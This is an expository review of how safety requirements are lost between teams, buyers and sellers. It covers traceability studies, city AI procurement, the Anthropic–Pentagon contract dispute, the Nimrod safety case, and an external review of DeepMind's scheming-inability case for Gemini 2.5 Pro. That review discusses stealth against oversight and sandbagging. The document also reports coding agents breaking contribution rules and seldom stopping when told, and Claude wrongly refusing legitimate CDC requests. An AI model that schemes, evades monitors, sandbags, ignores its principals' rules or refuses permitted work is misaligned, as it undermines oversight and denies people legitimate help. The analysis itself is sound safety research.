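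The top rows are probably the hardest to fill in later. Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, studied more than 100 practitioners and concluded that most problems blamed on poor traceability came from failing to trace what happened before anyone wrote the specification. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles on tracing requirements to their origins and found that researchers had still studied this kind of tracing much less than tracing requirements to code. The Brazilian project shows how hard origins can be to trace, since even the people involved disagreed about who had proposed the official vocabulary.

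Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a field called "requirement revealed" to experiment reports. An engineer who noticed that the model failed on Spanish messages would immediately record the new requirement in that field.

### Who pays for traceability

For *Why don't we trace?* (2023), Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz surveyed 55 software practitioners and interviewed 14. In the survey, 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle to better traceability, but only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits. A product owner said that those who benefit are mostly "not the people who pay the costs". Interviewees also said that no single role was responsible for the work.

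Traceability can then be worthwhile for a company and still not happen, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. The survey measures opinions, though, and data on actual costs are harder to find. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021), a review of earlier research, lists predicting costs and benefits among the field's open problems.

There is better evidence that traceability links help once they exist. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed gave 71 people maintenance tasks from real software projects, half of the tasks with traceability and half without. With traceability, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. They sketched their solutions on paper, so the experiment tested whether they understood what to change, not whether they could program it.

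Suppose a typical change takes ten hours and traceability links cut that by 24%, or 2.4 hours. If the links take 12 hours to create and maintain, the company recovers that time after five changes. But the product manager who spent the 12 hours may never make any of those changes.

Tracing less would cost less. *Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability*, a 2007 paper, argues that tracing everything is infeasible and that teams should keep the mission-critical links. An AI company could start with its safety requirements, but it would have to recognise them first. The language of a test set, for example, looks like a technical detail if nobody has asked which patients will use the product.

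The links also need upkeep. A trace to an old test set can mislead people, as can a safety case that nobody maintains.

### Documents nobody opens

One objection is that busy people already have more documents than they can read. Khuu and colleagues report that OpenAI's cards grew from one page for GPT-3 to about 60 for GPT-5, and that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds 200 pages. Some later OpenAI cards are much shorter, and people may still read the long ones, but each extra page makes an important sentence easier to miss.

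The clearest test of this objection concerns AI agents. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave agents built on four models real programming tasks from open-source projects that had written rules about AI contributions. Some projects banned these contributions, and others required the agent to disclose its involvement, run certain checks or leave a step to a human. In 347 runs where the rule was not in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened the relevant document only 12 times. They broke the rules in 248 runs, and in 242 of these they had never opened the document.

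One remedy is to put the rule in the agent's instructions. When Yang and colleagues copied the rule's exact text into an instruction file that loads automatically, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 77% of runs, up from 37%, and GPT-5.5 did so in 76%, up from 40%. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve.

Developers seldom include security requirements in their instruction files for coding agents. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 of these files and found test procedures in 75.9% but security requirements in only 14.8%. Adding every rule to the files could cause safety requirements to get lost again. The files already keep growing because developers rarely delete old instructions, according to the review of earlier work in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

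Showing agents the text also did little to make them follow rules that required them to stop. Even with the ban on AI contributions in front of them, three of the four agents never refused the work, and GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs. When Yang and colleagues then told agents exactly which clause of a ban they had violated and asked them to withdraw, the most compliant agent did so in seven of 30 runs. People may behave differently, and these agents had a task to finish. But so does a product team with a deadline, and "do not launch until someone covers the night inbox" is also a rule that requires stopping.

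## What happens when AI is bought

A requirement in a purchase contract has more force than one in an unread document, because the buyer can refuse to sign or to pay. The buyer decides what the product must do, and the seller may also set limits on how the buyer uses it. Most of the research concerns government purchasing, and the two main studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

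### From need to renewal

In an invented example, a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefits. The head of the benefits office worries that a wrong answer about a deadline could cost someone their home. At each step of a formal purchase, the people involved may write this worry down or lose track of it.

| Step | How the requirement can enter | How it can drop out |
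|---|---|---|
| Need | The office names the harm: a resident misses a deadline because of a wrong answer | The office asks for "a chatbot" |
| Solicitation | The city asks sellers how often their chatbot gets deadlines wrong | The city uses its standard software form, which asks about security and ease of use |
| Vendor's answers | The seller reports an error rate and describes the test questions | The seller writes "highly accurate" |
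| Evaluation | The city rejects any chatbot that makes too many errors | Errors become one score among many |
| Contract | The seller must correct wrong answers and compensate the city for harm | The city signs the seller's standard terms |
| Acceptance | Benefits staff try real questions before the city pays | Staff check only that the chatbot runs |
| Renewal | The city reviews the errors and tests new features | The contract rolls over, and the seller adds features under the old terms |

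A requirement that is lost early is hard to restore. Benefits staff can still test the chatbot's answers before the city accepts it, but if the contract never mentioned errors, the city may have to pay even if the chatbot fails.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a principle can survive this sequence, with the buyer turning it first into a requirement and then into a clause. For example, "human oversight" of a system that handles public casework could become a clause requiring that an official can override any AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

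The framework separates mandatory requirements, which every bid must meet, from evaluation criteria, which rank the bids, and acceptance conditions, which set out how the buyer will check the product before using it. Under the framework, representative users should do this checking in realistic scenarios, because an override button is useless if officials have no time to press it. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it on real purchases.

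### How seven US cities choose

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers also read the cities' handbooks and templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so the AI they used depended on what they bought.

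Cities bought AI through the same process they used for pencils and school buses. For a large purchase, that usually meant a request for proposals, in which the city describes what it needs and sellers respond in writing. The questions in the request largely determined whether anyone considered harm. Standard software forms included questions about security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems, but usually not about whether the product worked or whether the seller had tested it on data like the city's, because buyers assume that ordinary software does what its makers programmed it to do.

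Sellers did not volunteer this information. One employee's team bought a chatbot without considering that it might make things up, and the employee said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the seller. The safety requirement was missing from the start because nobody had asked a question that would have produced one.

Some cities asked harder questions, particularly those that already had a privacy programme or a law on surveillance technology. An employee whose organisation took what she called a "privacy lens" asked sellers where their training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Employees of cities without such policies spoke more favourably of AI for policing. Privacy requirements also lasted best among those that engineers described in interviews.

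Even a good question may not help if the buyer can't interpret the answer. A city privacy specialist described asking sellers for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match the data, without knowing which values were acceptable. Several employees wanted official thresholds, but reform efforts have deliberately left each city to set its own.

The scoring of proposals can also bury a requirement. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the seller's team, then met to choose three finalists. Suppose that the invented city adds "wrong answers about deadlines" as a fifth criterion, and that its committee simply adds up the scores. Seller A gets 13 on each of the other four criteria and 2 on wrong answers. Seller B gets 10 on each of the four and 12 on wrong answers:

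A: 4 × 13 + 2 = 54

B: 4 × 10 + 12 = 52

Seller A wins with a chatbot that the evaluators rated as unreliable. If the city had required a score of at least 8 on the question about wrong answers, it would have rejected A before comparing the project plans, even if the question and the answers had stayed the same.

It also matters whether the person who spots a problem can stop the purchase. In one city where every AI purchase needed a review, an IT director turned a product down when the seller told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Reviewers in some other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead because somebody overruled city standards that the seller had not met.

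### Purchases that skip the review

Many purchases never go through a request for proposals. Johnson and colleagues found several ways around it:

- City staff can buy anything below a certain price with a government purchasing card.
- Some tools are free, such as the basic version of ChatGPT.
- Companies, foundations and universities donate AI. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift".
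- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

A procurement director explained that price limits exist to "triage risk", so staff spend their time on the most expensive projects. Price is a reasonable guide to risk for school buses, where a bad purchase mostly wastes money, but the harm from an AI tool depends more on what people use it for. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor, and another city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. If the invented benefits office signed up for a free chatbot, a resident with a deadline would face the same risk as with an expensive one, but no evaluator would review the product.

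The paper concludes that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways, but nineteen interviews can't establish a proportion, and an IT department can't count tools it doesn't know about. The study does show that a city can write excellent questions for its formal requests and still miss a large class of purchases.

Three of the cities had responded by creating an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, so the review could also cover free and cheap tools. One of them built the review into an online system that already handled all its purchases, so staff were fairly confident they would catch any AI. Most of the cities had no such system, and their IT staff became involved only if a formal request went out.

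### What the contract says about harm

Cities lose most of their bargaining power once they sign a contract, and they often sign too early. They generally had to sign before they could use a paywalled product. After harms came to light, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, and cities often did not renegotiate. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the contracts set what the city would keep paying but not what the seller had to do if its AI harmed someone.

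Some contracts do deal with this. One specialist negotiated indemnification clauses, which settle who pays if, for example, a resident sues the city for bias. These clauses protect the city's budget and give the seller a reason to avoid harm, but they do not by themselves compensate the resident or correct the system. By contrast, one city that could not reach its supplier found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

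The buyer and seller usually start from contract templates that their lawyers wrote for ordinary software. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, has written a Vendor Agreement that a city can attach to its own contract. It requires the seller to prepare a plan for AI incidents, remedy those that occur, and give the government a way to monitor and audit how the AI performs. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. The clauses don't apply to purchases made by card or on the seller's own terms.

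The product can also change after the city has signed the contract. Suppliers added AI features to software that cities already used, and some refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others could not switch off AI features in software they relied on every day. The cities had not chosen to buy these features, so nobody had a reason under the ordinary procurement process to write a requirement for them.

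No one was clearly responsible for checking AI products once they were in use. Four employees worked for cities that evaluated the products themselves. One of these cities had bought a gunshot detection system, and staff invented their own measures because the seller provided neither results nor advice on testing. Seven employees thought evaluation was the seller's job, but if the seller expects the city to do it, nobody will.

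In one of the successes, a company selling autonomous drones told a city where its technology was inaccurate, and the city wrote a usage policy to keep the drones out of those places. The seller's domain assumption reached the buyer intact and changed what the buyer did. The researchers did not interview any sellers, though, so the complaints about uncooperative companies come only from buyers. Larger cities are also overrepresented.

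### What sellers disclose

A later study, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), examined the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a list of 23 open-ended questions for sellers to answer about an AI product. More than 300 public organisations use the FactSheet. The team interviewed nine people from companies that sell AI and ten from public bodies. Two researchers with technical expertise also scored 39 completed sheets, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, to give each answer 1 to 3 points for how much it disclosed.

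Sellers were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets received the top score for this. Twenty-two received the lowest score for describing their training data. One answer said only that the company had used "tens of thousands of images", and another, "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", could have described almost any product. Ten sheets received the middle score, typically because they named the type of data but not whom it represented.

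Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number for it. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 22 as the number of sheets with the lowest score for evaluation.) Sheets with numbers were often no easier to use. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a city could not tell from this what questions were in the test. None of the reported tests used public data, so a buyer could not compare products. Some sellers answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time.

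The interviews suggest several reasons for this. The Coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, so sellers treat them as advertisements, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Sellers also worry that competitors will use public-records laws to obtain what they tell a government. One seller called its methods "our edge". Some sellers cannot answer the questions because they build on another company's model and never learned what data went into it. Buyers do not always want technical detail either. One public finance specialist cared whether the product solved the problem, not how it worked.

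Trade secrecy explains the missing methods better than the missing test results. A company can publish how often its chatbot gives wrong answers without revealing how the chatbot works. A company that doesn't may be withholding poor results, or it may never have run a test. A blank answer looks the same in both cases, and the study does not separate them. The difference matters to a buyer because the seller knows about a danger in the first case, while nobody does in the second.

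Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is a poor tool for judging a product but a useful way to start a conversation. One seller wrote that the conditions under which its product performs badly "totally depend on the use case". A city can reply to such an answer by describing its own case and asking again. A privacy specialist recalled a seller that answered openly, if imperfectly, because it knew the questions were not "a 'gotcha'". The researchers recommend adding independent audits and trial runs, and advise the Coalition not to certify a product's quality from its sheet alone.

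This reply is reasonable, but the researchers had worked closely with the Coalition as volunteers, and they did not measure whether conversations brought out the missing facts. Someone on the buyer's side also has to notice what is missing, and many of the employees in the earlier study did not know what to ask. Someone who buys a tool by card may never talk to the seller. What a seller explains in a meeting can also be lost at the next handoff unless someone writes it into the contract. A follow-up study could compare the information on the sheet with what the buyer knew when they signed.

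### Private companies as buyers

There is little evidence on how private companies buy AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that downstream developers, and regulated firms such as banks, may not know about limitations that a company further up the supply chain has found. The paper is a Microsoft-funded legal analysis of UK and EU regulation and has no data on what firms ask their suppliers or what contracts they sign.

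The FactSheet study provides a little direct evidence, because many of the sellers were also customers of larger AI companies, which had not told them about the training data. Several sellers suggested that the FactSheet should offer standard answers for the most common models, and one said that "everyone is using GPT". If a frontier company supplied those answers once, hundreds of smaller sellers could pass them on. The standard answers would not cover facts about the finished product, such as how it performs on a particular city's questions.

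Private companies probably have some of the cities' other problems. Their staff can also sign up for free tools, and suppliers can add AI to software the companies already use. But sellers may tell a private buyer more, because it can promise confidentiality without worrying about public-records requests. A large bank also has more bargaining power than a small city. To find out how companies compare with cities, researchers would need to see the companies' questionnaires and contracts, which few companies have a reason to share.

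### Limits that sellers set

The cities mostly wanted more safety conditions than sellers would accept. But in 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) wanted a seller to remove limits that the seller insisted on.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed some uses that its commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million while those limits were in force. Anthropic had passed the government's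 security checks, including 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which the Department buys AI services. The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement also provides standard clauses for AI purchases, but those add duties for the seller, while Hegseth's prevents the seller from restricting lawful uses.

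Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Department that the two limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Part of Anthropic's objection on surveillance was that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, so its case was not purely technical. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

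The Department argued that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche put it in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, made the practical argument that the military faces uncertainty when it depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A commander who is unsure whether a contract permits an operation may have to stop and ask, possibly in the middle of a war.

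The two sides exchanged draft contract language for three months. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label US law provides for suppliers that might endanger national security. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Department had applied it under two laws.

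On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the Department could choose another supplier, but that the wider measures were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude posed a risk. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Department had acted because of a contract term it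 considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions about regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

This latest ruling may not be the last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

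Both sides had the two limits in writing, and senior people on each side discussed them directly, so the limits were not lost in a handoff. In Carlile's terms, this was a pragmatic boundary, where interests conflict. A clearer contract might still have prevented some of the trouble, because the two sides also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

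Apart from the dispute, the limits were also weak because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Department was using Claude Gov. A buyer can therefore break a contractual limit without the seller finding out. The refusals that the appeals court mentioned came from restrictions built into the model instead. The district court describes one such case, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but the case shows that built-in restrictions can block legitimate work if the buyer has the wrong version.

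A buyer can also avoid a seller's condition by choosing a different seller. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. If one of them signs a contract for "any lawful use", that contract will contain neither limit, and someone who later reads only that supplier's paperwork won't be able to tell that anyone had asked for them.

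## Safety cases as a way to carry requirements

A contract can state a safety condition without giving the reason for it or the facts it depends on. In industries such as nuclear power, rail and defence, engineers record all three in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

British law has required safety cases at nuclear sites since 1965, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying. Offshore operators have had to write them since 1992, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Regulators traditionally prescribed specific precautions, often in response to an accident. A safety case instead requires the organisation that creates a danger to work out what could go wrong and justify its own precautions.

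*Safety Cases*, a 2011 set of slides by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, lists four problems that led people to adopt safety cases. Evidence is scattered, nobody spells out the safety argument, rules come without their rationale, and developers know more about their products than the regulator does. All four problems also occur in handoffs between engineers, sellers and buyers.

### From hazard to evidence

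A safety case first describes the system and how people will use it. It then identifies hazards, which are possible sources of harm, and derives safety requirements from them. For each requirement, it claims that the system meets the requirement, gives evidence such as a test report, and explains why that evidence supports the claim in this setting. It also records the assumptions behind this argument.

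A trace links a test to a requirement. A safety case adds an argument for why passing that test would be enough to meet the requirement. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, which draws on Kelly's work, warns that people often neglect this argument, collecting evidence but leaving readers to guess how it relates to the requirement.

The manual describes three versions of a safety case. The preliminary version sets out how the team will meet the safety requirements, the interim version shows that the requirements have reached the specification, and the operational version, produced just before the system enters service, contains the full argument and evidence. After that, the owner has to review the case regularly and whenever the system or its use changes.

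### A safety case for the hospital's assistant

The maker of the invented hospital's message-sorting assistant could have written a small safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of drawing safety arguments as a tree. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that divides it into smaller claims is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution".

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
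| Top goal | Staff see at least 95% of urgent messages in time to act |
| Context | This hospital's patient inbox, day and night |
| Strategy | Staff see a message in time if the assistant flags it and someone reads the flag promptly |
| Goal A | The assistant flags at least 95% of the hospital's urgent messages |
| Solution for A | 95% recall on version 3 of the test set |
| Goal B | Someone reads every flagged message in time |
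| Solution for B | The staff rota |

Writing this down reveals two problems. The first is that the rota, which someone has to attach to support Goal B, has no night shift. The second is that the engineer copied 95% from the requirement into the specification, which leaves no room for human delay. If staff read 98% of flagged messages in time, the assistant has to flag about 97% of urgent messages (0.95 / 0.98) to meet the requirement.

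Now suppose the hospital hires a night nurse and staff read every flag in time. Both goals have a solution and the diagram looks complete, but nobody has written down the assumption that the hospital's messages resemble the test set, which was all in English. A fifth of the urgent messages are in other languages, so the assistant flags only 90% of all urgent messages and the top goal fails, even though every attached document is accurate.

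If the assumption had been on the diagram, a reviewer could have asked for evidence and found that it was false. The hospital could then have sent every message in another language straight to a nurse who reads that language. If the nurse recognised all the urgent ones, staff would see

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.96

and the top goal would hold without any change to the model. The case would then need a new claim about these nurses, with evidence that the hospital employs them.

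Although a safety case diagram can't make people think of their assumptions, it can give them a place to write them down. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published AI safety case template that lacks such a place. The template supports a claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is good enough.

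A safety case also needs an owner. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each write a separate safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority says this works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting. Military aircraft do many jobs, so their operator owns a single case that covers the equipment, the people and the surroundings. The hospital's assistant is closer to the military example because each hospital has its own patients and rotas. This suggests the hospital should own the case, although the vendor holds most of the evidence about the model.

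### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe, a danger that had existed for decades. The aircraft's safety case had been completed by 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

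BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems listed the danger from the pipe as hazard H73 but never properly assessed it, leaving it both "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, it left 40% "Open" and 30% "Unclassified".

The Review found that BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

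The case also rested on false domain assumptions, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out:

| What the safety case assumed | What was true in service |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
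| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Crews and maintenance staff could have corrected much of this, but they did not help write the case and few knew it existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

According to the manual, there is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft failed. Fuel probably overflowed from a valve and reached a pipe, both of which worked as designed. Each part could therefore have passed its own tests without revealing the danger.

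The loss of H73's status counts as a handoff loss because BAE Systems' reports recorded the hazard as open, but the people who signed them off treated it as closed. Reading the reports would have exposed the deliberate concealment, though better forms would not have prevented it. The Review also blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew, so they had little reason to look for a hazard that might prove them wrong.

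Anyone could have seen at the time that two-fifths of the hazards were still open, even without Haddon-Cave's later knowledge of which hazard had killed people.

Other industries had similar trouble. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard evidence that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. *The Nimrod Review* recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with front-line staff, and renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases.

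### What practitioners find hard

Even people who like safety cases find them difficult to maintain. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people to take part in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* and interviewed the nine who agreed. They included developers, safety analysts, academics and two assessors from a US federal agency. Between them, they had experience of cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft.

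Seven of the nine valued safety cases as a way for developers and assessors to communicate. One analyst said that writing the argument down led to the thought, "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" Nobody asked that question about the language of the hospital's test set.

In a follow-up survey, participants rated seven difficulties by importance. The size of the cases came first, because people struggle to navigate a large diagram. Haddon-Cave describes seeing GSN drawings that were yards long. Managing change came second. When a software requirement changes, someone has to find and revise every affected part of the case, and participants had no effective way to do this. *Safety Case Development* explains that a case usually refers to evidence in many other documents, so without good software only rigorous human review can keep the links consistent.

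Incomplete information ranked last of the seven, though participants rated it at least moderately important. They traced it to flawed safety requirements, gaps in testing and incomplete traceability. A safety case therefore can't make up for poor records from earlier in a project. Seven participants recommended starting the case early and updating it as the software develops.

The order of these difficulties is uncertain. Two of the survey's nine respondents probably skipped the questions about benefits, since averages such as 3.86 and 3.14 out of 5 are possible with seven answers but not with nine. People who agree to discuss safety cases may also think better of them than others do. Whether safety cases reduce accidents is a separate question. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020) calls for research into how and under what circumstances they meet the needs of safety assurance.

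### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Researchers began adapting the method to frontier AI in earnest in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is to show that the system is unable to cause one. Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

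DeepMind's claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. To do so, it argued, a model would need two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to evade oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on its goals. DeepMind then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of them. If H is severe harm, A is stealth and B is situational awareness, the argument is

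H requires both A and B

The model lacks A or lacks B

Therefore the model cannot cause H

The logic is valid, and the argument avoids the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good.

Six reviewers with no role in writing the case examined it for about one day a week over three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise its clear structure, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release those tests publicly. They also found it unusually open about arguments that might defeat it. But they could not establish what several important parts of the case covered:

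| Part of the case | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | How much harm counts as severe |
| The system | Whether it meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails |
| "Internal deployment" | Which teams would use the model, for what and under whose oversight, and whether this included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| Hazards and requirements | How DeepMind had identified hazards and derived safety requirements, because any such documents were not available to them |
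| Period of validity | What behaviour by a model would make the case invalid |
| Decision | Whether the case informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only research |

In other work, DeepMind had described severe harm as large enough to "significantly harm humanity", and left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. A reader with a different threshold could reach a different verdict from the same tests.

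The missing documents do not prove that a requirement was lost. DeepMind may have kept a hazard analysis private, or may not have written one for this project. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers at least disclose when they are withholding evidence and explain its role in the argument.

How serious these gaps are depends on what the case was for. The reviewers, who had also read the model card and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities), could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment. They judged it by the standards for deploying a dangerous system. If the case was an experiment, its vague terms can reasonably be left for later work. But if it helped justify a release, the people who approved that release needed to know which uses the case covered.

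Some of the reviewers' objections are to the argument itself. DeepMind had assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

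The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a scheming model would escape detection. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change that passes ordinary checks can do enormous damage. A model might need to avoid notice only once, which could take less stealth than the best humans have. In that case, tests showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth would no longer rule out severe harm, and the argument would have to rely on situational awareness.

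The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims about how the model behaved on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked either ability in real use. The case also did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Its conclusion could quickly become outdated, because situational awareness makes an AI product more useful and developers are trying to increase it.

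Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Closer contact might have settled some of their questions in an afternoon. METR, an independent evaluator, works more closely with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. The review took about four months of one person's time, and the reviewers acknowledge that companies under commercial pressure would want a faster process. QinetiQ's example suggests the risk of an independent adviser saving time by not reading the reports.

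### Arguing at release or throughout development

Feakins and colleagues think the problem begins earlier than any of the missing definitions. They argue that most safety cases for frontier AI justify a finished model at deployment, whereas a traditional safety case covers a system from early development until it leaves service. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the evidence. Testing a finished model and finding no danger is much weaker evidence of safety.

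Feakins and colleagues also challenge a common argument for AI safety cases, that the method has long been used in dangerous industries. They say this history is relevant only if AI companies also adopt the practices behind it, such as identifying hazards systematically and recording who accepted each remaining risk.

The paper's example concerns a model that might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer records that the training data contain relevant information, not all of which can be removed. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then adds another safeguard because this training is imperfect. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case contains separate claims about development, deployment and monitoring after release. The example is a sketch to show the method, which the paper does not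 apply to a real product.

A preliminary safety case, dated before training, would preserve the original requirement. If a team writes its case after seeing the test results, it can choose a claim that the results happen to support. Readers would see a requirement and a test that match, and would not know that the team had begun with a stricter one. Kelly warns of a similar problem, the "apologetic safety case", in which authors make excuses for a finished design because changing it would cost too much.

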